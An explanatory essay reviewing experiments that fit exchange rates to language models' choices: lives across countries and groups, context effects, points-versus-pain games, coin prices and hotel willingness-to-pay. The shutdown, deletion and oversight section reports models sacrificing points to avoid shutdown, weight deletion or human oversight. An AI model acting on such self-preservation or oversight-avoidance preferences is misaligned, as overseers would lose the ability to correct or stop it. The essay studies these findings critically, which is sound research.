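The cheese network never had to choose between one piece of cheese and two, but a prompt can offer a language model any amount of anything. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues varied amounts in this way to calculate language models' exchange rates between human lives in different countries. Their best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a utility to each of many outcomes and calculated which amounts have equal utility, rather than increasing the number of American lives until the model's choice reversed. The result therefore depends on several modelling steps as well as on the model's answers.

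### From forced choices to utilities

Each prompt describes two outcomes and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The model must answer only "A" or "B", and Mazeika and colleagues collect ten answers for each order of the two outcomes.

They tested 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs in their main set of 500 outcomes, which took about 179,000 answers per model. They then fitted their Thurstone model by adjusting its 1,000 numbers (a mean utility and a variance for each outcome) until the predicted percentages matched the observed ones as closely as possible.

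The researchers tested the fit by predicting the answers to pairs they had left out. GPT-4o's utilities predicted the majority answer 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to a simulated model that answered at random. Three randomly chosen outcomes formed a circle of preferences about 2.5% of the time for GPT-4o and 33% of the time for the random model. Among the models tested, those with higher scores on a general-knowledge test had preferences that fitted a single scale better.

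Two further results support the idea of a single scale. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible prizes. A linear formula applied to larger models' internal activations could also predict much of what the fitted utilities predicted. GPT-4o's answers clearly contain a ranking of very different kinds of outcome, but a ranking alone is not enough to establish an exchange rate.

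### Solving for equal utility

In the exchange-rate experiments, each outcome is an amount of some good, such as saving 500 Muslims or 600 Christians from terminal illness. The researchers first estimate a separate utility for each amount. They then fit a curve to the utilities for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the amount. They leave out any good whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. Setting two such curves equal gives a compensating quantity, such as the number of American lives that match ten Japanese lives. The rate per life depends on the number of lives unless the two slopes are equal, but Mazeika and colleagues report one rate for each pair of goods. They say that they combine "forward and backward comparisons", but give neither the formula nor the amounts.

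One possible method is to average the rates from the two directions. In the earlier example of two goods with logarithmic utilities, these were 2.6 and 2.2. Their geometric mean, 2.4, doesn't depend on which good comes first, but it doesn't match the agent's indifference point in either comparison.

By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in Nigeria most, followed by those in Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also valued one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

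### Small utility gaps and large rates

A large exchange rate doesn't require a strong preference between the groups. Suppose the curves for Japanese and American lives both have a slope of 0.4, and the Japanese curve is 0.92 higher. Because the slopes are equal, the exchange rate is e raised to the gap divided by the slope, which is e^(0.92/0.4), or about ten. If every outcome has a variance of 1, the model chooses ten Japanese lives over ten American lives 74% of the time, and 20 Japanese lives over ten Japanese lives only 58% of the time.

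The rate in this example is large partly because the model responds weakly to the number of lives. With a slope of 1.84, the same gap of 0.92 would give a rate of only 1.65. Reports of fitted exchange rates should therefore include the slopes, so that readers can tell a strong preference between groups from a weak response to numbers.

By the same arithmetic, utilities can correlate highly across versions of a prompt even when the exchange rates differ widely. To check robustness, Mazeika and colleagues translated their prompts into six other languages, altered the punctuation, reworded the question, relabelled the options and put the question after long software logs. The utilities from each version correlated highly with the originals. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and a new wording typically moves each good's whole curve up or down by 0.2. The old and new utilities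 then have a correlation of about 0.98, but the gap between two curves typically changes by 0.28. At a slope of 0.4, that is enough to double or halve the exchange rate.

Some of the reported rates are also extrapolated beyond the amounts tested. In one experiment, the good was a year of healthy life for a named person, and the plotted curves cover about 0.1 to 10 years. Within that range, a pair of options can offer one person at most about 100 times as much as another, but the chart of exchange rates has a scale from 0.00001 to 1,000. Any rate more extreme than about 100 to 1 comes from extending the curves to amounts the model never compared.

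That experiment is also the basis for the claim that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The prompt referred to the model only as "you". A reader re-ran parts of the experiment on the smaller GPT-4o mini and found that it valued years given to "you" much more when the prompt didn't describe "you" as an AI assistant, so it may not have taken "you" alone to mean an AI. This test doesn't establish how GPT-4o interpreted the word, but it makes selfishness a doubtful explanation.

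### The later version of the paper

The version that Mazeika and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025 keeps the claim of ten American lives for one Japanese life. It moves the method and charts to an appendix and leaves a short summary in the main text.

It also acknowledges that each outcome describes a change from a starting state that the prompt doesn't specify. For example, a model that believes someone has already cured cancer may place little value on the news of a cure. The researchers report little distortion from this in practice, but say that utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable. The problem can also affect rates within one model, because the model may assume different starting states for different countries.

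### Fitting in two stages

In an online debate between readers and the paper's first author, one objection concerned the two-stage fit. The first stage treats every amount as a separate outcome, so it doesn't require more of a good thing to have higher utility. The reader who re-ran the code found cases where the fitted utility of $600,000 was higher than that of $800,000. The model almost certainly doesn't prefer the smaller sum, and such an error can distort the utilities of everything compared with either sum. The reader suggested fitting the logarithmic curves directly to the choices, or at least requiring larger sums to have higher utilities.

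The first author replied that estimating the utilities separately lets researchers test whether they follow a logarithmic curve. They usually did, and the researchers excluded goods whose utilities didn't. Swaps between neighbouring amounts are normal with noisy data, and the first author reported that money amounts often fell into the right order when the researchers compared every pair.

This is a good reason to start with separate utilities, but not to calculate the final rate from them. Once the logarithmic form has passed its test, a single fit would use the data more efficiently and estimate the uncertainty directly. The cut-off for a good fit is also fairly loose. A mean squared error of 0.05 means that a typical utility is 0.22 away from the curve. At a slope of 0.4, that is equivalent to changing the amount by a factor of about 1.75. These errors are large enough to matter, even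 though the curve is more accurate than any one point because it averages over several amounts.

### From answers to willingness to trade

Another reader objected to the phrase "willing to trade off". Someone who hears that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life might expect it to recommend such a sacrifice in military advice, count a Japanese life ten times as heavily when comparing charities, or accept ten times as many workplace deaths among American employees. The experiment didn't test any of these. The model only had to answer with a letter, and a person who found the question absurd might also do that without intending to act on the answer.

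The first author agreed that models might behave differently if they thought their choices had real consequences, but argued that hypothetical preferences still matter. Most of us would worry about someone who said they hated the people of some country, even without evidence of violence. The first author also cited an experiment in which models gave free-form answers to questions such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

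That result shows that the utilities predict more than single-letter answers. But the museum fire is hypothetical, and nothing in the question suggests that it is real, so the experiment compares two kinds of stated choice. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment, which is closer to the disputed step, stated preferences had no detectable effect on how well the models worked.

### News or a choice

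The reader who re-ran the code raised the most informative objection and included an experiment with it. The reader argued that models may treat the prompt as a choice between two pieces of news, whereas the exchange rates are based on the assumption that models are deciding who lives.

If you hear that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria, you mainly learn about the recovery, because malaria is common there. If you hear the same about someone in the United States, you also learn that someone caught malaria there, which could mean an outbreak. You might reasonably prefer the first piece of news even if you value both lives equally.

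In one reader's test, GPT-4o mini had a 68% probability of choosing $30 over saving a person from terminal illness. Its explanation mentioned the benefit of the money but not that the person would die. When the first author tried the same prompt, the model chose to save the person more than 95% of the time. The reader then found that the probabilities varied between identical requests. This one answer is therefore weak evidence about the model's values, although the explanation suggests how the model could interpret the question.

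The reader next rewrote the prompts to make the alternatives exclusive, so that each option specified who would die as well as who would survive. For example, one option saved 600 Christians while 500 Muslims died, and the other saved the 500 Muslims while the 600 Christians died. Repeating the full experiment on GPT-4o with both versions gave much smaller exchange rates for the new version.

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original prompt | Exclusive alternatives |
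|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Value of a Nigerian life, in Japanese lives | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Value of a Muslim life, in atheist lives | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the new prompt reduced the gap between American and Japanese lives by 71% and the gap between Christian and atheist lives by 81% on a logarithmic scale. Even with the original prompt, the re-run gave a rate of 6.2, compared with about ten in the paper.

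If GPT-4o had already interpreted the prompt as implying that the other group would die, stating this would not necessarily have changed the rate. Suppose each person's death counts against an option exactly as much as their rescue counts for it. Mentioning the deaths then doubles the utility gap in every comparison, but a gap of zero stays zero, so the indifference point does not move. The fall from 6.2 to 1.7 means that the model interpreted the two prompts differently, weighted stated deaths differently from rescues, or responded to the new wording in some other way.

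The first author replied that the original prompt deliberately asked about states of the world relative to an assumed baseline. Making the alternatives exclusive describes different states, so the utilities could differ. The first author also said that the wording "who would otherwise die" clearly implied exclusive alternatives, and that adding it had barely changed the size of the utilities. The actual prompts mentioned only terminal illness, not malaria, and because terminal illness exists everywhere, mentioning it doesn't suggest an outbreak.

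The reader answered that the first two replies were hard to reconcile and the published chart appeared to come from prompts without the extra wording. In any case, "who would otherwise die" doesn't say what happens to the people in the other option, so it doesn't test the same thing as the rewritten prompt.

If the first reply is right that the utilities measure how good a piece of news is against an assumed background, they don't measure what a life is worth on its own. But the rewritten prompt isn't necessarily more accurate. A question that mentions deaths explicitly looks more like an ethics test, and developers may have trained the model to treat groups equally in such questions. The lower rates could come from that training, from a better understanding of the choice, or from both.

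### Allowing the model to call two options equal

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the effect of forcing a choice. When they gave GPT-4o a neutral option, it rated lives from different countries as equal, and the main finding that it valued them unequally did not reappear.

They also asked five models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, for instance by reversing the order of the answer scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions.

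A neutral answer doesn't prove that the exchange rate is one. A model with a slight preference might still call two options equal, particularly if its training encouraged that answer. Varying the number of lives with the neutral option available would be more informative. If GPT-4o still calls the groups equal at 50 lives against 10, it may be refusing to compare them.

### Reasoning before answering

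In the online discussion, the first author said that letting models reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to one. They compared answers with and without reasoning to slow and fast thinking in people, and accepted that a model has no single utility function. How good an outcome seems may depend on how much computation the model can use to consider it.

The first author expected to add these results to the paper soon, but the NeurIPS version doesn't include them. Without the numbers, we can't tell whether reasoning removes the differences between groups or only shrinks them. We also can't tell whether reasoning changes the model's preference between groups or makes the model respond more to the number of lives, which would also bring the rates closer to one.

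A model would probably reason before making a serious decision about lives, in which case exchange rates from its single-letter answers would predict that decision poorly. The rates could still apply where developers turn reasoning off to save time or money.

### Newer models and different names for one group

In October 2025, the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium (2025) published results from a similar experiment on newer models, because the models in the original paper were no longer close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at one eighth of a black life and one eighteenth of a South Asian life. GPT-5 valued lives in the nonwhite groups almost equally, but valued a white life only a twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave results similar to GPT-5's. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast treated the groups roughly equally. A follow-up in November reported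 unequal rates between people of different political affiliations.

The differences between sexes were smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a woman at about 1.5 men, and GPT-5 Mini valued a woman at 4.35 men.

These results show that GPT-4o was not the only model with large fitted rates. They don't resolve the objections to the prompt, because Arctotherium used much the same method. One of the comparisons provides a check on the method, because the list of groups included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two names for largely the same people. If the rates measured the value of people's lives, the rate between these two groups should be about one.

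The exchange rate between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" was far from one. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants above every other group in that comparison, and more than 40 times as much as native-born Americans. It valued illegal aliens less than every group except agents of US immigration enforcement. GPT-5 valued legal immigrants about 11 times as much as illegal aliens, and undocumented immigrants about as much as legal ones.

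The two terms have very different political associations, and the models evidently respond to them. This may still be a bias worth correcting, since it could affect a model's advice, but the models are responding to the words as well as to the people they describe. Other rates may contain a similar effect, which experimenters could estimate by giving each group several names.

### The same choices in five writing tasks

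Language models usually make choices about values while doing a task someone has given them, such as writing an article. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task changes the utilities. They asked five models to make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no writing task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, before choosing.

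The 50 outcomes covered human lives, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own future. The researchers tested all 1,225 pairs 20 times in each context, for a total of 122,500 choices per model. They fitted a separate set of utilities for each context.

The overall order barely changed between contexts (the average rank correlation was 0.96), largely because the list included outcomes as far apart as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The order within categories was less stable. For human lives, the correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71 across the models. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

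The researchers then divided one outcome's utility by another's and compared this ratio across the contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank significantly | Largest ratio divided by smallest, median pair | The same, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 | 10 |
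| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 | 46 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 | 156 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 | 76 |

Comparing the largest and smallest of five values exaggerates the typical change. Between two contexts, the ratio for the median pair changed by a factor of about 1.55. Sampling noise also adds to the gap between the largest and smallest estimates, so a good comparison would be the same calculation for five repeats of one context.

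### Why these ratios are different exchange rates

Trhlik and colleagues describe their ratios as exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another. These are ratios of utility levels, which differ from the compensating quantity that Mazeika and colleagues calculated. A ratio of utility levels needs a zero point, and Trhlik's team set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context.

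That choice makes some ratios very unstable. If outcome A has a utility of 2 and outcome B's utility rises slightly, from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio falls from 20 to 6.7. The largest changes in the table probably involve outcomes with utilities near zero. The researchers also ignore the signs of the utilities, so the ratio stays the same if B's utility changes from 0.1 to -0.1, even though B has gone from slightly good to slightly bad.

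The zero point can move too. Suppose that in a news article, the utilities of A and B are 3 and 1 above that of "no change". In a Reddit post, the model likes "no change" 0.5 more and everything else the same. Measured from "no change", the utilities of A and B become 2.5 and 0.5, so their ratio rises from 3 to 5. The model would still make the same choices whenever "no change" isn't an option.

Dividing by the utility of a large sum of money, such as $1 million or $100 million, should avoid most of the problems that arise when the denominator is near zero. With this method, the ratio for human lives varied by a factor of about 1.89. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double between contexts, but this follows only if utility is proportional to money.

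Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and each tenfold increase in money adds 0.25. A life with a utility of 1.25 is then worth $10 million, and a life with a utility of 1.5 is worth $100 million. The utility-level ratio rises by a factor of 1.2, while the compensating sum rises by a factor of ten. The actual compensating sums could therefore vary much more than the ratios do. If the slope of money's utility is the same in each context, the change in the sum depends on how much the life's utility changes relative to that slope.

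The study included several amounts of money, so its data could provide a monetary equivalent for each context. But every human-life outcome involved one death or one year of life, so the data can't show how many lives in one region are valued the same as one life in another.

Changes in rank are better evidence, because they don't depend on the choice of zero point or unit. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing a change to an AI system's values or design ranked above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. This was true for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

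### One set of weights or several

These results may occur because a model has one set of goal weights that the prompts measure badly, or because it has different weights in different contexts.

The results from the rewritten prompts and the two names for one group suggest bad measurement, because in both cases a change in wording that shouldn't matter much had a large effect on the rate. Differences between writing tasks are harder to dismiss as errors in wording. In a related experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had models compare countries on questions such as which is more democratic or has "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task altered the choices significantly in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the prompt and 5% for changing the sampling temperature. All five models also ranked countries of the Global South higher in a video script than they did on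 average across contexts, a shared shift that random errors wouldn't produce.

Even a consistent shift may not come from the model's goals. For example, a model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to say. Trhlik's team acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user wants.

To separate the explanations, an experimenter could first vary the wording within each context. The experimenter could set ten Japanese lives against a growing number of American lives, state clearly who dies under each option, and find the switch point for ten wordings in each of the five contexts. If the switch points range from 10 to 40 American lives in every context, depending on the wording, the differences between contexts could easily be measurement error. If they cluster around 12 in video scripts and 30 in news articles,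 each context has its own stable rate. The experimenter should also run separate sweeps for each pair of American, Japanese and Nigerian lives, to check that within each context the American-Japanese rate multiplied by the Japanese-Nigerian rate gives the American-Nigerian rate.

Stable rates could still reflect only what the model thinks it should write. The second step is to give the model a decision with consequences in each context, such as dividing a limited medical budget between two countries in a realistic simulation. The experimenter would predict each decision twice, once with the rate from the matching context and once with a single rate estimated from all the contexts. If the matching rates predict better, that would be evidence that the model acts on different weights in different contexts. If the single rate predicts at least as well everywhere, one set of weights is enough,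 and the differences between the sweeps were probably errors. If neither predicts better than assuming that the model values all lives equally, the fitted rates describe little beyond how it answers questionnaires.

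## Language models facing graded costs and prices

Some researchers, unlike Mazeika and colleagues, have tested language models by directly varying the cost of a choice over a range, using threatened pain or shutdown as the cost. In related experiments, researchers charge models coins, give them tedious work or have them book hotel rooms.

### The points game

Biologists sometimes test how much cold an animal will put up with to reach better food. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, turned this idea into a text game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. It is instructed to maximize its points, but also told that picking 3 brings a momentary feeling of pain, rated from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Picking 2 avoids the pain but earns one point less than picking 3. In a second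 version, picking 2 brings pleasure, and again earns one point less than picking 3. Picking 1 never makes sense, because 2 gives more points and is at least as good in every other way.

Keeling and colleagues ran each intensity 50 times on each of nine models. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs, so they all understood the rules. On the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ mostly took the three points when the pain was mild and mostly gave up a point when it was severe. GPT-4o and Command R+ also gave up a point for enough pleasure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never did. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity, so their results show only that avoiding even the mildest pain was worth more than a point to them. The researchers suspect that safety training explains this avoidance.

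The researchers also described the pain in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Command R+ gave up the point to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of runs with "extremely intense" pain and in only 8% with "excruciating" pain. The models may not have ranked the words as the researchers intended, and a switch point on such a scale means little unless the model treats each step as worse than the last.

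The experiment was motivated by a debate about whether language models can feel anything, but Keeling and colleagues don't present it as a test of whether they can. A model could represent how strongly pain motivates people, and use this to imitate them, without being motivated by pain itself.

### Shutdown, deletion and oversight

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced pain with outcomes that could affect an AI system. Across five versions, picking 3 brought a period of shutdown, human oversight, restricted capabilities or reduced computing power, or a chance that someone would delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). In a sixth version, picking 2 brought free time. The researchers tested eight models at every intensity from 0 to 10, with 50 runs each. At intensity 0, nothing happens to the model, so it has no reason to give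 up a point.

Intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome. The paper's text gives the number of switch points between 0 and 10 as 15, but its results table lists 16. These switch points come from five models.

| Model | Deletion | Shutdown | Restricted capabilities | Reduced computing power | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
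| GPT-4o | 3.9 | outside 0–10 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | outside 0–10 | outside 0–10 | outside 0–10 | no significant effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.5 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

No model had a switch point within the range for free time.

Mikaelson and colleagues then applied a stricter test of coherence, which only five combinations passed. Intensity had to have a significant and fairly large effect, and the percentage of runs in which the model took the points could never reverse direction from one intensity to the next. With 50 runs per intensity, chance alone can cause a reversal, so a model that takes the points in 50, 49 and then 50 runs at three successive intensities fails. GPT-4o failed for deletion, even though its choices changed completely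 across the range of intensities. Five is therefore probably an underestimate of how many combinations showed a systematic response to intensity. But passing the test doesn't establish a trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 passed for deletion by taking the three points only when the chance of deletion was zero, as a model with a simple rule against deletion would.

An intensity of 0 tests whether models respond to the amount or just to the words. For shutdown, GPT-4o's fitted curve implies that it took the three points only about 10% of the time at intensity 0, even though the prompt promised no shutdown. The curve for free time implies the same percentage, so GPT-4o usually gave up a point for free time of zero length. In both cases, mentioning the outcome seems to have mattered much more than its size.

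A model might also avoid shutdown just to keep earning points in later rounds. To test this, the researchers told the models that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch points barely moved, which is evidence against this explanation for that model. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, with its switch point falling from 7.3 to 3.8. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial support for the explanation. But the slope changed only from -0.20 to -0.16, and with 10 runs per intensity instead of 50, even an unchanged slope would probably have missed the usual threshold for significance.

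### Why an intensity is not yet a price

Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch point for restricted capabilities was 5.2, so we might say that an intensity of about 5 is worth one point to it. This isn't yet an exchange rate between two goals, because an intensity of 5 isn't an amount of anything. On the shutdown scale, 0 means no shutdown and 10 means the longest shutdown imaginable, so two models that both switch at 5 could have interpreted it as very different lengths, such as an afternoon and a thousand years. Similarly, if a model switches at 7 for oversight and 3 for shutdown, we can't conclude that it is less averse to oversight. The prompt about restricted capabilities even used a scale from "no shutdown time" to "the longest shutdown imaginable", apparently by mistake. Gemini's result on that prompt was the only one that Mikaelson and colleagues placed in their highest category of coherence.

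The deletion scale is different, because its numbers stand for probabilities, with 10 meaning certain deletion. If a model values points linearly and weighs outcomes by their probability, then at the switch point

3 - pD = 2, so D = 1/p,

where p is the probability of deletion and D is how bad deletion is, measured in points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points at 40% and avoided them at 50%, so D is between 2 and 2.5 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is about 9.5 points, and for Claude Opus 4.1 it is more than 10.

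These are proper exchange rates if the assumptions hold, but Sonnet 4.5's rate is hard to believe. It implies that, to the model, losing its weights is about as bad as losing two and a half points that can't be exchanged for anything. A rule such as "avoid deletion once its probability reaches 50%" would produce the same choices.

The instruction to maximize points also makes the switch point harder to interpret. A model that picks 3 at every intensity may not mind shutdown, or it may mind a great deal but follow the instruction anyway. A model that picks 2 may dislike shutdown, or it may take the warning about shutdown as a hint that the user wants it to be careful. The switch point therefore depends on how the model interprets instructions and how strongly it follows them, as well as on how it weighs shutdown against points. The result would be easier to interpret if the instruction were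 dropped and the points could be exchanged for something the model is known to choose.

### Moving the incentive

Changing the incentive can reveal whether a switch point reflects a trade-off, as with the agent that needed three coins to open an exit. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection normally leaves both players with nothing, but in the altered game the responder gets 40 points for rejecting.

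Twelve small open models played the responder against fixed offers of 10 to 50 points, so the results didn't depend on another model's offers. A responder that cares only about its own points should accept every offer in the standard game and reject offers below 40 in the altered game. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason before answering, had this threshold in the altered game. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more.

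The other models failed in different ways. Qwen3-14B raised its threshold from 25 to 33, which was the right direction but not far enough. Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both games, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the standard game but had one at 30 in the altered game. People are usually said to reject offers below roughly that level, and Bin Tareaf takes the similarity as a sign that the model had memorized the human result.

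A responder that also cares about fairness should still change its threshold in the altered game, though not to exactly 40. Suppose it subtracts half a point for every point by which the proposer comes out ahead. An offer of x is then worth x - 0.5(100 - 2x), or 2x - 50, so the responder's threshold in the standard game is 25. If unfairness doesn't matter to it after a rejection, its threshold in the altered game is 45. A threshold above 40 can therefore reflect a real preference, but a responder with this preference wouldn't keep its threshold at 25.

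All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about the most capable models, but the same test can be run on those too. If a model in the points game accepts up to a 40% chance of deletion to keep one point, it treats deletion as equivalent to losing 2.5 points. If the options become 1, 2 or 4 points, avoiding deletion means giving up two points, and the model should accept up to an 80% chance. A model with a rule against chances of 40% or more would still switch at 40%.

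The same change would help with scales that have no unit. We couldn't predict how far the switch point for shutdown would move, but it should move to a higher intensity. Experimenters could also relabel the scale to run from 0 to 100. A model that switched at 4 should then switch at about 40.

### Paying with coins

In Tagliabue and Dung's experiment with four rooms of letters, the room with a model's favourite topics cost 20 coins to enter and the room of criticism cost 2. When entry was free, Claude Sonnet 4 chose an average of 55% of its letters from the favourite room. With prices, this fell to about 28%, close to the 25% expected from reading equally in every room. Each session began with four free letters, so the percentage after the prices took effect may have been even lower.

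Sonnet 4 had trouble with the task, so this fall may not be simply a response to the price. The model often got stuck repeating the same actions and stopped making progress after 5 to 10 minutes of a 20-minute session. It didn't understand that one entry fee let it read as many letters as it liked, so it sometimes paid, left without reading anything, and paid again. The coins had no stated use, so the model had little reason to save or spend them. Claude Opus 4 handled the task better and still read more from its favourite room than from any other.

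In another condition, rooms paid coins instead of charging them. The favourite room paid 2 and the criticism room paid 20. Choosing the favourite room over the criticism room therefore left the model 18 coins worse off in both conditions, so a model that places a fixed value on coins should treat the two conditions alike.

| Model | Letters read with prices: favourite, criticism | Letters read with rewards: favourite, criticism |
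|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.0, 4.0 | 3.6, 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.8, 3.6 | 2.5, 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.3, 2.8 | 2.3, 5.8 |

All three models shifted towards the criticism room when it offered a reward, and the two Sonnets reversed their preference. Rewards seem to have had more influence than equivalent prices, so a single exchange rate between coins and topics wouldn't predict behaviour in both conditions. Part of the difference may arise because the models could collect a reward each time they entered a room. Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the criticism room repeatedly and ended with an average of 1,150 coins.

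Each room had only one price per condition, so the results don't reveal a switch point. An experimenter could vary the favourite room's price from 0 to 40 coins while keeping the other prices fixed, and let the model exchange leftover coins for extra time. This would make the coins worth saving, so the price at which the model began to prefer another room would be easier to interpret.

### Paying with work

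Wang and colleagues let models choose between shorter and longer tasks, with the extra work as the disincentive. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. For most tasks, the pairs ranged from 5 versus 10 items up to 80 versus 160, with 30 trials for each pair.

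For each model and task, the researchers fitted a curve showing how the probability of choosing the shorter version changed with its length. They then averaged this probability over the range of lengths and compared the averages for tedious and creative tasks. The gap was larger in more capable models. Among nine models that always reason before answering, the gap's correlation with a general capability index was 0.83. The more capable models in this group chose shorter tedious tasks and longer creative ones more often. Among nine models that don't reason first, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant.

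A point where one of these curves crosses 50% is an indifference point, but it compares two amounts of the same task rather than two goals. If a model is equally likely to choose 20 temperature conversions or 40, the number it would most like to do is probably somewhere in between. To get an exchange rate, an experimenter would need to have the model choose between two kinds of work. If a model is indifferent between 10 metaphors and 25 conversions, those 25 conversions are the compensating quantity for the 10 metaphors. When both options are burdens, the model should switch away from the conversions as their number grows. A model that enjoys the metaphors would switch at the same point as one that only dislikes them less, so the experimenter would also need to offer the option of doing nothing to tell them apart.

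The same models chose between questions to answer, and Wang and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a question affected the choice. On a scale where a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one, a question gained 204 points if it had a high potential to be helpful and lost 310 if the asker wouldn't welcome an honest answer. If the effects add, a question with both features is 106 points less attractive than one with neither. But this comparison depends on how the researchers defined "high" as well as on each feature's importance. Using a feature measured in money avoids that problem.

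### Willingness to pay

Economists use choices between priced products to estimate willingness to pay, the amount of money that would just offset an improvement. Suppose the value of a hotel room is

β_view × view + β_price × price,

where view is 1 for a harbour view and 0 for a city view, and β_price is negative. The willingness to pay for the harbour view is -β_view/β_price. If the view adds 0.6 to the log-odds of choosing a room and each extra dollar takes away 0.01, the view is worth $60. The noise scale cancels, as it does for a switch point. A choice between two rooms therefore doesn't have to be close to 50% to help estimate the price, provided the formula is right.

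In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Reusens, Goethals and colleagues applied this method to three models. Each model chose one room from each of 240 different pairs at a Hong Kong hotel, with prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers compared the estimates with those that Lorenzo Masiero and colleagues had obtained from people in 2015.

| Willingness to pay, in HK$ | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
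|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel's club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Right to cancel | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Use of a smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |

All three models valued the view less than people did, and valued club access and the right to cancel much more. Some of these figures are unstable. Swapping the order of the two rooms lowered Llama's value for the view from HK$511 to HK$193 and raised GPT-4o's from HK$116 to HK$365.

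The descriptions also affected the estimates. Each model's willingness to pay for the club roughly halved when the prompt no longer said that it included breakfast and evening cocktails. Adding a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats almost doubled Gemini's value for the harbour view and more than quadrupled the other two models' values. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. However, the changes affected more than the wording, since a club known to include breakfast is a better product than one with unspecified benefits. Repeating the same facts at greater length would be a cleaner test of whether wording alone sways a model.

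Information about the user had the largest effect. When the prompt described a business traveller who wanted a comfortable stay and whose company was paying for everything, GPT-4o's value for club access rose from HK$1,349 to HK$12,730, and Gemini's rose to HK$92,562. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so these estimates show only that price had almost no effect on the choices, as it should if someone else is paying. For a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini always picked the cheaper room. The formula then gives no estimate, because any small enough value for the other features would fit the choices equally well.

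### PriceBench

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) covered more models and a wider range of prices. The benchmark has 3,600 choices between two or three hotels, based on 179 real properties in New York with prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. Kireyev gave each choice to 28 models, with the hotels listed in two different orders. Five models chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, so their choices gave no usable estimates.

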